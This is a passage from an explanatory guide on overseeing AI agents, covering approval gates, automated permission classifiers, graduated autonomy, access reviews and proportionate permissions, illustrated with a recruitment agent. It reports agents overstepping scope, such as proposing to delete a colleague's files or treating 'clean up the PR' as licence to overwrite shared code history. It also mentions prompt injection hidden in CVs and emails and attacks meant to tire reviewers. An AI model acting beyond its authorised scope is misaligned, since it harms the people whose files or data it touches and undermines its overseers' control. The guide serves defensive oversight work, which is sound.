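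Letting a reviewer edit an action is sometimes more useful than asking them only to approve or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person for confirmation or hand them control, so that they can change the values or add information before the action runs. It also warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

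The recruitment agent's main approval, the reviewer's shortlist, already comes at a good point in the process. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, also keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Asking a recruiter to confirm all 12 invitations would add little, because the reviewer has already made the important decision and the runtime check can compare each invitation with the shortlist.

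The employer should also test whether its approvers are paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change actions and how quickly they respond. Neither measure is conclusive, since a good agent also produces few rejections. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a more direct test, which is to plant errors in the agent's output and record whether the reviewer catches them. It also recommends rotating reviewers and choosing people who do not benefit from approving the work. A recruiter with a target for filled vacancies, for example, would be a poor choice to approve extra interviews.

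### Reducing prompts with sandboxes and better planning

A sandbox removes the need for some approvals by limiting what an action can damage. An agent that can change only temporary copies of files may not need to ask before each edit. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

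An agent can also plan its work so that fewer steps need approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on the label-tracking defence FIDES. If an action fails the label check, a person can approve it instead. Prudentia gives its model the labels and rules in advance, so the model can avoid reading untrusted text until it has to.

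The system can also ask the user to endorse a source. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten tasks, each of which would need approval because the email is untrusted. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one decision. But the user has to read the email carefully, because a hidden eleventh task would also become trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues measure the burden on people in two ways. If *v* is the number of approvals a task needs:

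- human-in-the-loop load = the total of *v* over all completed tasks
- TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*

For example, if an agent completes three of four tasks with 0, 1 and 3 approvals, its load is the total, 4. It completes 25% of the tasks with no approvals (TCR@0), 50% with at most one (TCR@1) and 75% with at most three (TCR@3). These measures make comparisons fairer, because earlier studies often compared a protected agent that could not ask for approval with an unprotected one that never needed to.

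On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the approval load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals. It needed no approvals on WASP, a second benchmark whose tasks never require the agent to plan from untrusted data. The tests assumed that people would approve every legitimate request, so they measured how often the agent asks for approval, not how well people decide.

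### The case for and against automated approvers

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to have a model answer them. Claude Code's auto mode has done this by default for new sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. Its classifier has a fast first stage that allows actions that look safe and a slower second stage that reasons about the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so text planted in a web page can't influence it directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

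Anthropic's strongest evidence is the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, in which auto mode blocked 89%. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so having a similarly inattentive person review what the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models provided most of the protection.

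Auto mode does less well when a dangerous action resembles something the user asked for. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than users wanted and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. It usually detected the danger but interpreted the user's request too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy proposed code changes, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

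Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a more serious weakness. When they ran three programming agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, the products' automated approvers allowed 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

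Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the approvers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
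| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model did not help as much. Codex and Qwen Code made no fewer of these errors with one. Claude Code made fewer only because the stronger model refused to judge any action that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. The added sentences came from the same rules that defined the correct answers, so the table shows the approvers under favourable conditions. The results are still a practical reason to write an authorised scope and give it to whatever checks the agent. When the agents received the scope too, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

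The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic's test used commands that looked dangerous, while Yang and colleagues included ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Inviting the wrong candidate is an example of the latter.

An automated approver can reasonably replace human approval of routine, reversible actions, since people barely read those prompts. It is a poor substitute when the organisation has reserved a decision for a person, because it may not know the relevant facts and can't be accountable for the outcome. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

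### Raising and lowering autonomy

The cyber agencies advise organisations to extend an agent's autonomy in stages, with evidence before each stage that the agent is ready for more. They call this graduated autonomy.

That evidence has to come from checking the agent's work, because a long run of approvals may only reflect tired approvers. Dayos, for instance, has a reviewer audit a sample of its agent's fully automated tickets every two weeks. The number of checked actions matters too. If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate:

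*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent makes no errors in 60 trial actions, its error rate could still plausibly be 5%. After 300 actions without an error, it could still plausibly be 1%. Neither figure covers attacks or situations that did not arise during the trial.

The employer could use this approach for rescheduling interviews, which the recruitment agent currently passes to a recruiter. The figures are again invented.

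| Stage | Entry in the record | Control | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent suggests a new time; recruiter makes the change | No permission to move events | 60 suggestions checked, no errors |
| 2 | Agent moves an interview after approval | Gate holds every move | 300 moves checked, no errors; hidden instructions in test emails fail |
| 3 | Agent moves an interview alone, once per candidate and within five working days | Gate holds any other move | None; someone checks a weekly sample |

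A small employer may never reschedule 300 interviews, in which case it should stay at stage 2. The saving would be small anyway.

An agent should lose autonomy faster than it gains it. The cyber agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. *R-BED* (2026) gives example rules: serious harm stops the system until someone reviews it, repeated near misses require a fix, and expired evidence no longer supports deployment. A backlog of warnings that reviewers can't handle also triggers escalation, because the system isn't being monitored if nobody reads its warnings. For serious risks, the team that fixes a fault can't also verify the fix.

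Changes to the agent also weaken earlier evidence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate when adding a tool. An employer can apply the same rule internally by returning the agent to stage 2 after changing its model or calendar tool.

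Each change to an agent's autonomy has to be made in both the record and the approval gate. If the employer lowers the agent's autonomy only in the record, the agent can still move interviews without approval. If an engineer removes the gate without changing the record, the agent gains autonomy that nobody approved. When autonomy is being increased, the owner should approve the new entry before the engineer changes the gate. After a fault, the engineer should tighten the gate first, cancel any unused approvals, and then have the owner update the record.

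## Access reviews and the evidence on how well they work

An agent can end up with too much access even when every control works as configured, because its job changes while its permissions stay the same. Suppose the employer buys booking software that sends the interview invitations, but leaves the recruitment agent connected to the mail service. The runtime check would still let the agent send invitations, because the rule allows them. Someone has to review the permission and decide whether the agent still needs it.

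### What an access review is

Companies developed access reviews for staff accounts. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a periodic, compliance-driven process in which managers, application owners and security administrators verify what users may do. The main aim is to revoke excessive access, but reviewers may also find missing permissions or permissions that nobody is responsible for. The analyst firm KuppingerCole classes access reviews as detective controls, which find problems that already exist. Each review covers a single point in time.

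Monitoring instead tracks what an agent does, usually continuously. If the recruitment agent's account could open salary records but had never done so, monitoring would show nothing unusual, but an access review should find the permission. The attack in the cyber agencies' procurement scenario also raised no alerts. The organisation had assessed permissions only at deployment. A later review could have removed any unneeded access to email or contracts before the attacker used it.

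An audit of the review process checks whether reviewers finished on time, whether the right people made the decisions, and whether anyone carried them out. A company can pass with poor decisions as long as it has a record of them. A security test looks for ways around the controls, for example by hiding instructions in a CV. It can show that an attacker could misuse a permission, but not whether the agent's job needs that permission.

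### One review cycle

A review starts with a list of the agents that are running and the credentials that still work. The company can build this list by looking up which programs have received tokens from its authorisation server, which roles exist in its databases and cloud accounts, and which machines contact a model provider. Its register of agents is a poor source because it omits any agent that nobody registered. Applications bought from outside need a separate check. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that when a company has several identity stores, the accounts of people who have left can remain in outside applications. It recommends reviewing non-human accounts as well as human ones.

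The employer then reconciles the list with the register. With L as the set of live agents and R as the set of registered ones, there are two differences to resolve:

| Difference | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L − R | An agent is running that nobody registered | Suspend its credentials and find out who started it |
| R − L | A registered agent no longer runs | Revoke its credentials and close its entry |

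For example, an engineer might copy the recruitment agent to try a newer model and forget to switch the copy off. If the copy uses the same database role, a reviewer who compared that role with the scope record would find nothing wrong. Only the list of live agents would show that two programs use the role.

For each agent that remains, someone collects its effective permissions, including inherited and delegated ones, and a record of which ones it has used. Agents' own logs can be a weak source for that record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing records of agents' runs through a monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. With such a log, a reviewer could see that the recruitment agent moved an interview, but not when, or whether a recruiter had agreed. The calendar's log may fill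 the gap if the agent has its own account there. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the responsible party, the approval and the number of times the agent has used that approval, in a store the agent can't change.

The owner named in the scope record then decides on each permission. An engineer can prepare the decision but may not know that recruiters stopped using a function months ago. The owner needs to see each permission in plain language, with the reason for it given in the permission inventory, the date it was last used and any changes since the previous review. A head of recruitment can judge "mark a shortlisted candidate as invited" much more easily than `EXECUTE ON FUNCTION mark_invited(integer)`.

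Finally, an engineer changes the setting in the system that enforces it, updates the record and verifies the result. A closed ticket is weak evidence that the access is gone, because the agent may still hold a token from before the change, have the same permission through a group, or reach the data through a sub-agent. The most direct check is to attempt the removed action with the agent's own credentials, on test data if possible, and confirm that the target system refuses it. Someone should also run one of the agent's ordinary tasks to check that the agent still works.

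### What the standards require

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls used by US federal agencies, lets each organisation decide how often to review accounts. Its control AC-2, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, requires organisations to review accounts for compliance with their account management rules. They must also notify account managers, within a period they set, when an account is no longer needed, when a user leaves or changes jobs, or when a person's need for information changes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* lists service accounts among the control's examples of account types.

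A second control, AC-6(7), covers what accounts may do. As worded in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Least Privilege*, the organisation reviews the privileges of certain roles or classes of users, checks that they are needed, and reassigns or removes them where necessary. The organisation chooses which classes to review and how often, so a narrow choice could leave out its agents. According to the official discussion, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*, the need for a privilege may change with the organisation's mission, technology or threats.

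ISO/IEC 27002, an international code of practice for information security, has a related control, 5.18. Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management* lists it as a counterpart of AC-2, so a company may be able to use one review as evidence for both.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to organisations that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the Council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. Requirement 7.2.4, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires organisations to review user accounts, including those of outside vendors, at least every six months. It became compulsory after 31 March 2025.

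Requirement 7.2.5.1 covers application and system accounts. According to Cloudaware, the organisation uses a targeted risk analysis to decide how often to review them. Under both requirements, the organisation must correct inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the access remains appropriate.

| Requirement | Accounts covered | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | All account types, including service accounts | Organisation chooses |
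| NIST AC-6(7) | Roles or classes the organisation chooses | Organisation chooses |
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts, including vendors' | At least every six months |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts | Set by a risk analysis |

Neither PCI requirement mentions AI agents, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines an account as identifying "an individual or process", so an agent with its own service account would most naturally come under 7.2.5.1. That requirement suits agents well because its stated purpose, which WithPCI reproduces, is to find rights left over after a system's functions change.

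An agent that works through an employee's login is harder to review. A reviewer would check the login every six months, but would judge its access against the employee's job rather than the agent's task. If a finance manager needs to issue refunds and the agent only needs to look them up, the reviewer would correctly approve the login, leaving the agent able to issue refunds.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners deals specifically with agents but sets no interval for reviews. It advises organisations to reconcile their register periodically with the live set of agents, log changes to identities and privileges, and audit regularly for drift, impersonation or misconfiguration. It does not recommend periodic access reviews, although some summaries say it does. An audit of changes could miss a permission that was excessive from the start and has never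 changed.

More specific requirements may come from NIST, which is planning five "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53 to different kinds of AI system. One will cover single agents and another will cover groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

### How much access is unneeded

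Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten identity management experts, who estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a cloud analysis in which 99% of permissions were unused. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts were estimating how much access people don't need, and some unused permissions are needed occasionally.

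Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that AI agents load from a workspace. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in these files had no matching control in the software around the agent. The study measured unenforced limits, not unused permissions, but the result matters for access reviews because an owner who reads the instruction file to learn what an agent can do will probably think the agent is much more restricted than it is.

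### How well reviewers decide

*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) used interviews to find out why access reviews are difficult. The problems included the number of decisions, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Reviewers also need context, such as what a user's job involves and how the access policy has changed over time.

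Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap to supply that context and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. Better presentation can evidently save reviewers time without making their decisions much more accurate.

Baumer and colleagues describe why reviewers tend to leave existing access in place. Permissions may have names that mean little to a department head, who then guesses and usually keeps them. Reviewers who remove something a colleague needs also face complaints and take the blame, whereas if they approve something unnecessary, probably nobody notices, and they share the responsibility with everyone who approved it earlier. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions doesn't necessarily help. One expert's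 organisation required a note for every permission, and a reviewer filled in each one with question marks.

In a real case that Baumer and colleagues cite, reviewers revoked 1.2% of the permissions they examined. That is far below the experts' estimate of 22.8%, but the estimate is for organisations in general, and a company that has already reviewed its permissions several times should have fewer left to remove.

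An experiment can measure mistakes directly because the researchers know the right answers. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 university students to review 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department. Half the permissions were excessive, and a one-page document contained the information needed to identify them. One group had to choose every answer. The software preselected "accept" for every permission in the second group and "reject" in the third, and participants in both groups could change any answer.

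| Preselected answer | Permissions accepted | Excessive share of those kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "reject" led people to remove more permissions, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The averages across all groups imply that a typical participant left about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions in place and removed about 9 of the 80 legitimate ones. Reviews can therefore remove a lot of unneeded access, but even people with all the necessary facts made many mistakes.

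Blanket approval also occurred in the experiment, where one participant accepted all 160 permissions. Another rejected them all, and both were following the preselected answer. The six people who finished in six minutes or less had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, a measure that gives equal weight to granting the right permissions and withholding the wrong ones. Leaving every permission unchanged would have scored 87.2%, so on average these six reviews were worse than no review. Among all participants, time spent did not predict accuracy, but people's ratings of their own performance did. An organisation could ask reviewers how confident they are and have a second person check any suspiciously quick review.

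The students had clear information, and nobody would suffer from their decisions, so real reviewers may well do worse. Excessive permissions are probably also harder to spot when they are a minority. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment, though the finding that preselection didn't improve accuracy does little to promote that software.

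Both experiments concerned access for people. Removing an agent's permission may be socially easier, because no colleague loses anything. But the agent's owner still wants it to work, and the names of tool functions are at least as obscure as those of staff permissions.

### Frequency and accuracy

A simple model shows why frequent reviews don't make up for careless ones. Suppose an organisation reviews access every *T* days, and each review catches a particular excessive permission with probability *d*. The first review comes, on average, *T*/2 days after someone grants the permission, and it takes an average of 1/*d* reviews to catch it. The permission therefore lasts for an average of:

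*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

Participants in the experiment removed roughly three-quarters of the excessive permissions. With *d* = 0.75 and a review every 90 days, an excessive permission would last 75 days on average. If a fifth of permissions are excessive and reviewers revoke only 1.2% of the total, *d* is at most 0.06, and the average rises to about four years. Even the four-year estimate is optimistic, because the model treats each review as independent, and a reviewer who misunderstood a permission in March will probably misunderstand it again in June.

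Reviewing more often helps only if reviewers remain careful. If the organisation halves the interval from 90 days to 45 and its reviewers become half as likely to catch each problem, the average time before a problem is caught rises from 75 days to 98. This is a realistic danger. According to Baumer and colleagues, access reviews are usually yearly, but some organisations run them quarterly because they fear that too few people will take part. Large organisations may not finish one review before the next begins.

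Access reviews may work better if they ask for fewer decisions. Baumer and colleagues suggest that a review could cover only permissions that have changed or that nobody has reviewed. They also suggest grouping related decisions, so that a reviewer can remove all of a person's access at once. This grouping would also work for removing an abandoned agent's access.

### Agents that exist for minutes

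Quarterly reviews, which practitioners often recommend, seem pointless for agents that last only minutes. If a company starts 1,000 agents a day and each runs for ten minutes, about seven are running at any moment. A quarterly review of live agents would therefore examine about seven of the 90,000 that ran during the quarter. The reviewers might also not know about some of the others, because operators can't always see when an agent creates sub-agents, according to the cyber agencies.

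However, the permissions usually last much longer than the agents. Software typically creates these agents from a template that sets their tools, role and token contents, and the template may stay the same for a year. If an owner reviews the template, one decision covers all 90,000 agents.

That works only if no agent can have more access than its template. With G(*a*) as the permissions an agent holds in fact and T(*a*) as those in its template, the system that issues credentials has to enforce:

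G(*a*) ⊆ T(*a*)

Unless sub-agents' tokens are limited to the permissions in the reviewed template, a parent agent could give a sub-agent extra rights that no reviewer would see. Someone should compare a sample of the issued tokens with the template to confirm that this limit holds. The review must also cover the program that creates the agents, because it runs permanently and can usually grant every permission in any of its templates.

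A second way to deal with short-lived agents is to let access expire by default. The cyber agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and limits on how long each entitlement lasts. Access then ends if the owner does nothing, instead of continuing.

A token's expiry does not end the agent's permission. If an agent's role can always obtain another ten-minute token, the agent can keep the same excessive permission for years. The permission itself needs an end date, after which the authorisation server refuses to issue new tokens for it.

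An owner who receives forty renewal requests at once may also approve them all without checking, as some reviewers do. The closest evidence in the experiment comes from the group whose answers were preset to "reject", which removed more permissions but was no more accurate. Default expiry should therefore reduce forgotten access, but it will probably also interrupt some legitimate work, and it won't make owners better at judging what an agent needs.

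The third approach is to start a review when something relevant changes, as AC-2's notices to account managers allow. Some changes are easy to detect. The employer's software can report a new tool or a different model, and the personnel system records when an owner leaves. But a model provider might change what runs under the same model name, and the employer would have to rely on the provider to announce it.

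A change of purpose is the hardest to detect, because people often start using an agent for something new without telling anyone. In the procurement scenario, connecting the tool that the attacker later compromised would have been a clear trigger for a review. But the other agents came to rely on the procurement agent gradually, so no single event would have triggered one. Triggers can lead to earlier reviews, but organisations still need regular reviews to catch gradual changes and unreported events.

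A combination of these methods suits the recruitment agent. The employer could create a separate copy for each vacancy from one template, with permissions that expire on the planned closing date. The head of recruitment would review the template every six months and after any change to its tools, model or purpose. If the head of recruitment left, the successor would review it before the next vacancy. When post 417 closed, an engineer would try to read an application with that copy's credentials. If the database returned one, the engineer would need to remove the remaining access.

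## Judging whether permissions are proportionate to the documented purpose

In an access review, the owner needs a standard for deciding which permissions the agent should keep. A permission is proportionate to the documented purpose if it passes three questions:

1. Does it serve the documented purpose?
2. Would a narrower permission do?
3. Does its benefit justify the harm it could still cause?

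If a permission doesn't serve the documented purpose, the owner removes it, unless the work has changed and the record needs updating. If a narrower permission would be enough, the owner narrows it. If the permission could still cause too much harm, the owner can require approval for each use, and should remove the permission if approval doesn't reduce the risk enough.

The benefit in the third question is what the employer would lose by switching to the best alternative. If a recruiter could send an invitation in five minutes, the agent's permission to send it is worth five minutes of work, however valuable the interview is. That benefit has to be weighed against the risk, which IMDA treats as a combination of how likely a failure is and how severe it would be. Some risk always remains, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable, so someone accountable has to answer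 the third question.

### The test in European law

These questions resemble the proportionality test that European courts apply to public measures. A measure must be appropriate to its aim and necessary to achieve it, and its disadvantages must not outweigh its advantages. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019) attributes the principle in EU law to a 1970 judgment of the Court of Justice and compares these three steps to German administrative law. In the *Fedesa* case of 1990, the Court held that an authority choosing between several appropriate measures must take "the least onerous".

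The EDPS tests necessity before weighing advantages and disadvantages, because an unnecessary measure fails whatever its benefits. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that an agent needs only free and busy times can reject full calendar access without estimating how much harm it could do.

For personal data, the same idea appears as data minimisation, which limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) that this rule "gives expression to the principle of proportionality". The case concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online and required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" so that it could personalise its messages. The Court found that the company did not need this to sell a ticket, because a generic greeting was a workable and less intrusive solution. France's highest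 administrative court, the Conseil d'État, then applied the ruling, reasoning in *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional* that an optional field would still let the company address people as they were used to.

Some of this reasoning carries over to an agent's permissions. The narrower alternative has to work in practice, and a common business habit does not make access necessary. According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary on the case, *CJEU, judgment of 9 January 2025, C-394/23, Mousse*, customers' right to object did not make the data collection necessary either. Similarly, being able to revoke a permission at any time is no reason to grant it. Safeguards can also help a measure that fails the final weighing, and requiring approval is one such safeguard for an agent.

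Other parts of the legal test apply less well to agents. The test protects people from interference with their rights, but an agent has no right to its permissions, so an employer can restrict them without justifying this to the agent. An employer can also experiment more easily than a legislature, for example by removing a permission from a test copy of the agent and rerunning last month's tasks. Many permissions, such as permission to delete a software backup, may involve no personal data, and in those cases the employer applies the test by choice.

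When an agent does handle personal data, the employer must consider more than its own risks. If the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an impact assessment, Article 35 requires the assessment to cover whether the processing is necessary for its purposes and proportionate to them. An access review can use this assessment as evidence, but passing the three questions doesn't prove that the processing is lawful.

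### A quarterly review of the recruitment agent

Suppose the employer set up the recruitment agent in a hurry and gave it 12 permissions without applying all the settings described earlier. A year later, the head of recruitment carries out a quarterly review covering 90 days, in which the agent handled five vacancies, read 600 applications and sent 40 invitations. All the figures are illustrative.

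| Permission | Documented reason | Uses in 90 days | Worst consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read applications for its vacancies | To rank applicants | 600 | Applicants' personal details leak | Keep |
| Save a ranking | To give the reviewer the result | 5 | The reviewer overlooks a strong applicant | Keep |
| Read the shortlist | To check each candidate before inviting them | 40 | The names of shortlisted people leak | Keep |
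| Send the invitation template | To invite the candidate | 40 | The wrong person receives an invitation | Keep |
| Mark a shortlisted candidate as invited | To prevent a second invitation | 40 | A candidate never receives an invitation | Keep |
| Create interview events | To hold the slot | 40 | False interviews fill people's calendars | Keep |
| Share a candidate's file with a listed interviewer | To let the interviewer prepare | 40 | An interviewer sees the wrong file | Keep |
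| Read interviewers' full calendars | To find a slot | 40 | Details of private appointments leak | Narrow to free and busy times |
| Read the recruitment mailbox | None | 90 | Years of correspondence leak | Amend the record to allow replies to invitations only |
| Cancel all of one day's interviews | To warn candidates if the office closes | 0 | Every candidate that day loses an interview | Require approval |
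| Change the list of interviewers | To replace someone who is ill | 3 | Any employee could receive candidates' files | Remove |
| Read salary records | None | 14 | Colleagues' pay leaks | Remove |

The agent can edit the list of interviewers and share files with anyone on it, so it could add any employee and then send that person a candidate's file. The editing permission looks harmless by itself, because the agent changes only a few names. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* warns that reviewing permissions one at a time may miss an agent's power to enable someone else's access. The owner has to remove one of the two permissions, and removes the editing permission because a recruiter can easily make three changes a quarter by hand.

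The agent used the mailbox daily, although nobody had documented this access. A recruiter had connected it so that the agent could spot requests to reschedule and pass them on. Frequent use doesn't authorise the access, so the head of recruitment suspends it and asks the three questions as if the agent had never had it. Passing on these requests helps the employer interview the people it has invited, so it fits the purpose. However, the agent doesn't need the whole mailbox, because a separate address could receive only replies to invitations. A reply could still contain a hidden instruction, but the agent's other permissions would limit the damage. Once someone else has approved the new entry, an engineer gives the agent access to the new address.

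The review changes the totals as follows:

| Total | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | 12 | 10 |
| Permissions usable without approval | 12 | 9 |
| Permissions with no documented reason | 2 | 0 |
| Applications, messages and salary records the agent can read | 19,450 | 720 |

Before the review, the agent could read 600 applications, 18,000 messages and 850 salary records. Afterwards, it can read the same applications and 120 replies. The number of permissions fell by only 17%, but the number of records it can read fell by 96%, so a count of permissions would greatly understate the effect of this review.

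### Permissions for emergencies

The agent had gone all year without using its permission to cancel a day's interviews. If the employer automatically removed permissions unused for 90 days, it would find this one missing when it was needed, such as when a burst pipe closed the office. But leaving the permission in place is also hard to justify, because an attacker could use it at any time.

A time-limited grant suits this kind of permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes temporary grants that are shorter for more powerful permissions. In its example, an agent may hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. The proposal has no experimental results, but the employer could adopt a simple version in which either of two recruiters can activate the permission for 20 minutes. The permission would then be available for 20 minutes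 per emergency instead of for all 2,160 hours of the quarter.

The agent may not need even that permission. If a recruiter could phone the day's eight candidates in half an hour, the owner should remove it. A company that interviews 300 people a day at several offices has a much better reason to keep it. That company should also rehearse the procedure once a year, because an unused permission can stop working without anyone noticing.

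### Why usage is weak evidence of need

Usage figures alone would have misled the head of recruitment. The emergency permission looked unnecessary because it was the only one with no uses, while salary access looked necessary because it had 14. Those 14 uses came from recruiters asking the agent whether candidates' pay demands fitted the team's salaries, although the agent's record forbids it to open salary data. The log counted this misuse as use, as it would a successful attack.

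Software that adjusts permissions to fit past use has the same weakness. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for Amazon's cloud that takes an existing policy and a log of requests, for example from 90 days, and finds the tightest readable version of the policy that still allows every logged request. The tool reduced the actions that policies allowed by up to 99%, and the new policies still allowed a separate set of real requests kept for testing.

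D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests, which they consider reasonable because developers often try out an application before opening it to users. The assumption is much riskier for a working agent that reads messages from outsiders. If a hidden instruction had made the recruitment agent open salary records, the tool would have kept the permission that the attacker used.

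A short log can also miss legitimate needs. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) studied 4.7 million log entries from 38 people at a software company. Active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months. Policies based on longer logs generally blocked less legitimate work but also allowed more unneeded access. Sanders and Yue excluded accounts used by programs because they behaved so consistently that good policies were easy to derive. Their study predates today's AI agents, which may be harder to predict than those programs.

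Logs still help reviewers decide what to ask. If a permission has never been used, the reviewer can ask what it is for, and if the agent often uses an undocumented one, the reviewer can ask who introduced that use and why. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* similarly treats repeated use in the logs as a reason to propose making a permission permanent, but requires the owner's approval because frequent need doesn't show that permanent access is safe.

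### Rewriting the record to fit the access

An employer can eliminate undocumented permissions in two ways. With G as the permissions granted and S as those documented, the review aims for:

G − S = ∅

The employer can do this by removing permissions from G or adding them to S. Adding them is easier because nobody loses access and nothing stops working. The head of recruitment could have added "read salary records, to check candidates' expectations", and the next review would have found no discrepancy. If this happens often enough, the record only describes what the agent can already do and no longer limits it.

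The railway case offers a parallel for amending an agent's scope. A company that relies on a legitimate interest to process data must tell people what that interest is when it collects the data. Thomas Helbing concludes that a company can't supply this legal basis afterwards. An amendment to an agent's scope should likewise authorise only future actions. The 90 uses of the mailbox should stay on file as out-of-scope actions even after the new entry takes effect.

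Someone other than the person who wants the access should approve the amendment. For example, the assessor in Standard Intelligence's method could judge the mailbox entry. In a small company, the only available approver may be a director who knows little about the agent. This is a weaker check, but the director can still ask why the agent needs the access.

Each new reason should have a date and an author, and the employer should keep the earlier versions. If the agent began reading the mailbox in January and the reason is dated the following December, a later reviewer can see that the access came first. The approver also needs a new risk assessment that assumes the agent doesn't yet have the permission. Otherwise, they may treat a year without visible harm as proof that the access is safe.

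These safeguards apply to one amendment at a time, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into excessive access. If an owner adds one permission each quarter to an original seven, the record will contain 19 after three years, even though no review considered more than one addition. The owner should therefore also compare the current record with the original, perhaps once a year.

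Widening the purpose can do more damage than adding a permission. If someone adds "and carry out related recruitment tasks" to the agent's purpose, access to salaries and the whole mailbox could pass the first question. In 2013, European data protection authorities criticised similarly broad purposes, including "IT-security purposes" and "future research", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Purpose limitation clarity at last*.

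A reviewer can test whether a purpose is specific enough by trying to name a few plausible actions that it rules out. If there are none, the owner should rewrite the purpose before anyone judges the permissions. For agents with many jobs, IMDA's case study of the assistant OpenClaw recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Each agent then has a purpose specific enough to review, but the employer has more agents to review and must also check what they could do together.

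### When the purpose has really changed

Refusing every amendment would also be a mistake, because work changes. EU data protection law allows for some change too. In an opinion that predates the GDPR, the Article 29 Working Party (2013), a group of national data protection authorities, explained that using personal data for a different purpose is not automatically incompatible with the original one. It listed several factors to consider:

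- how the two purposes are related
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, and what people can reasonably expect
- the nature of the data and the effect on the people concerned
- the safeguards

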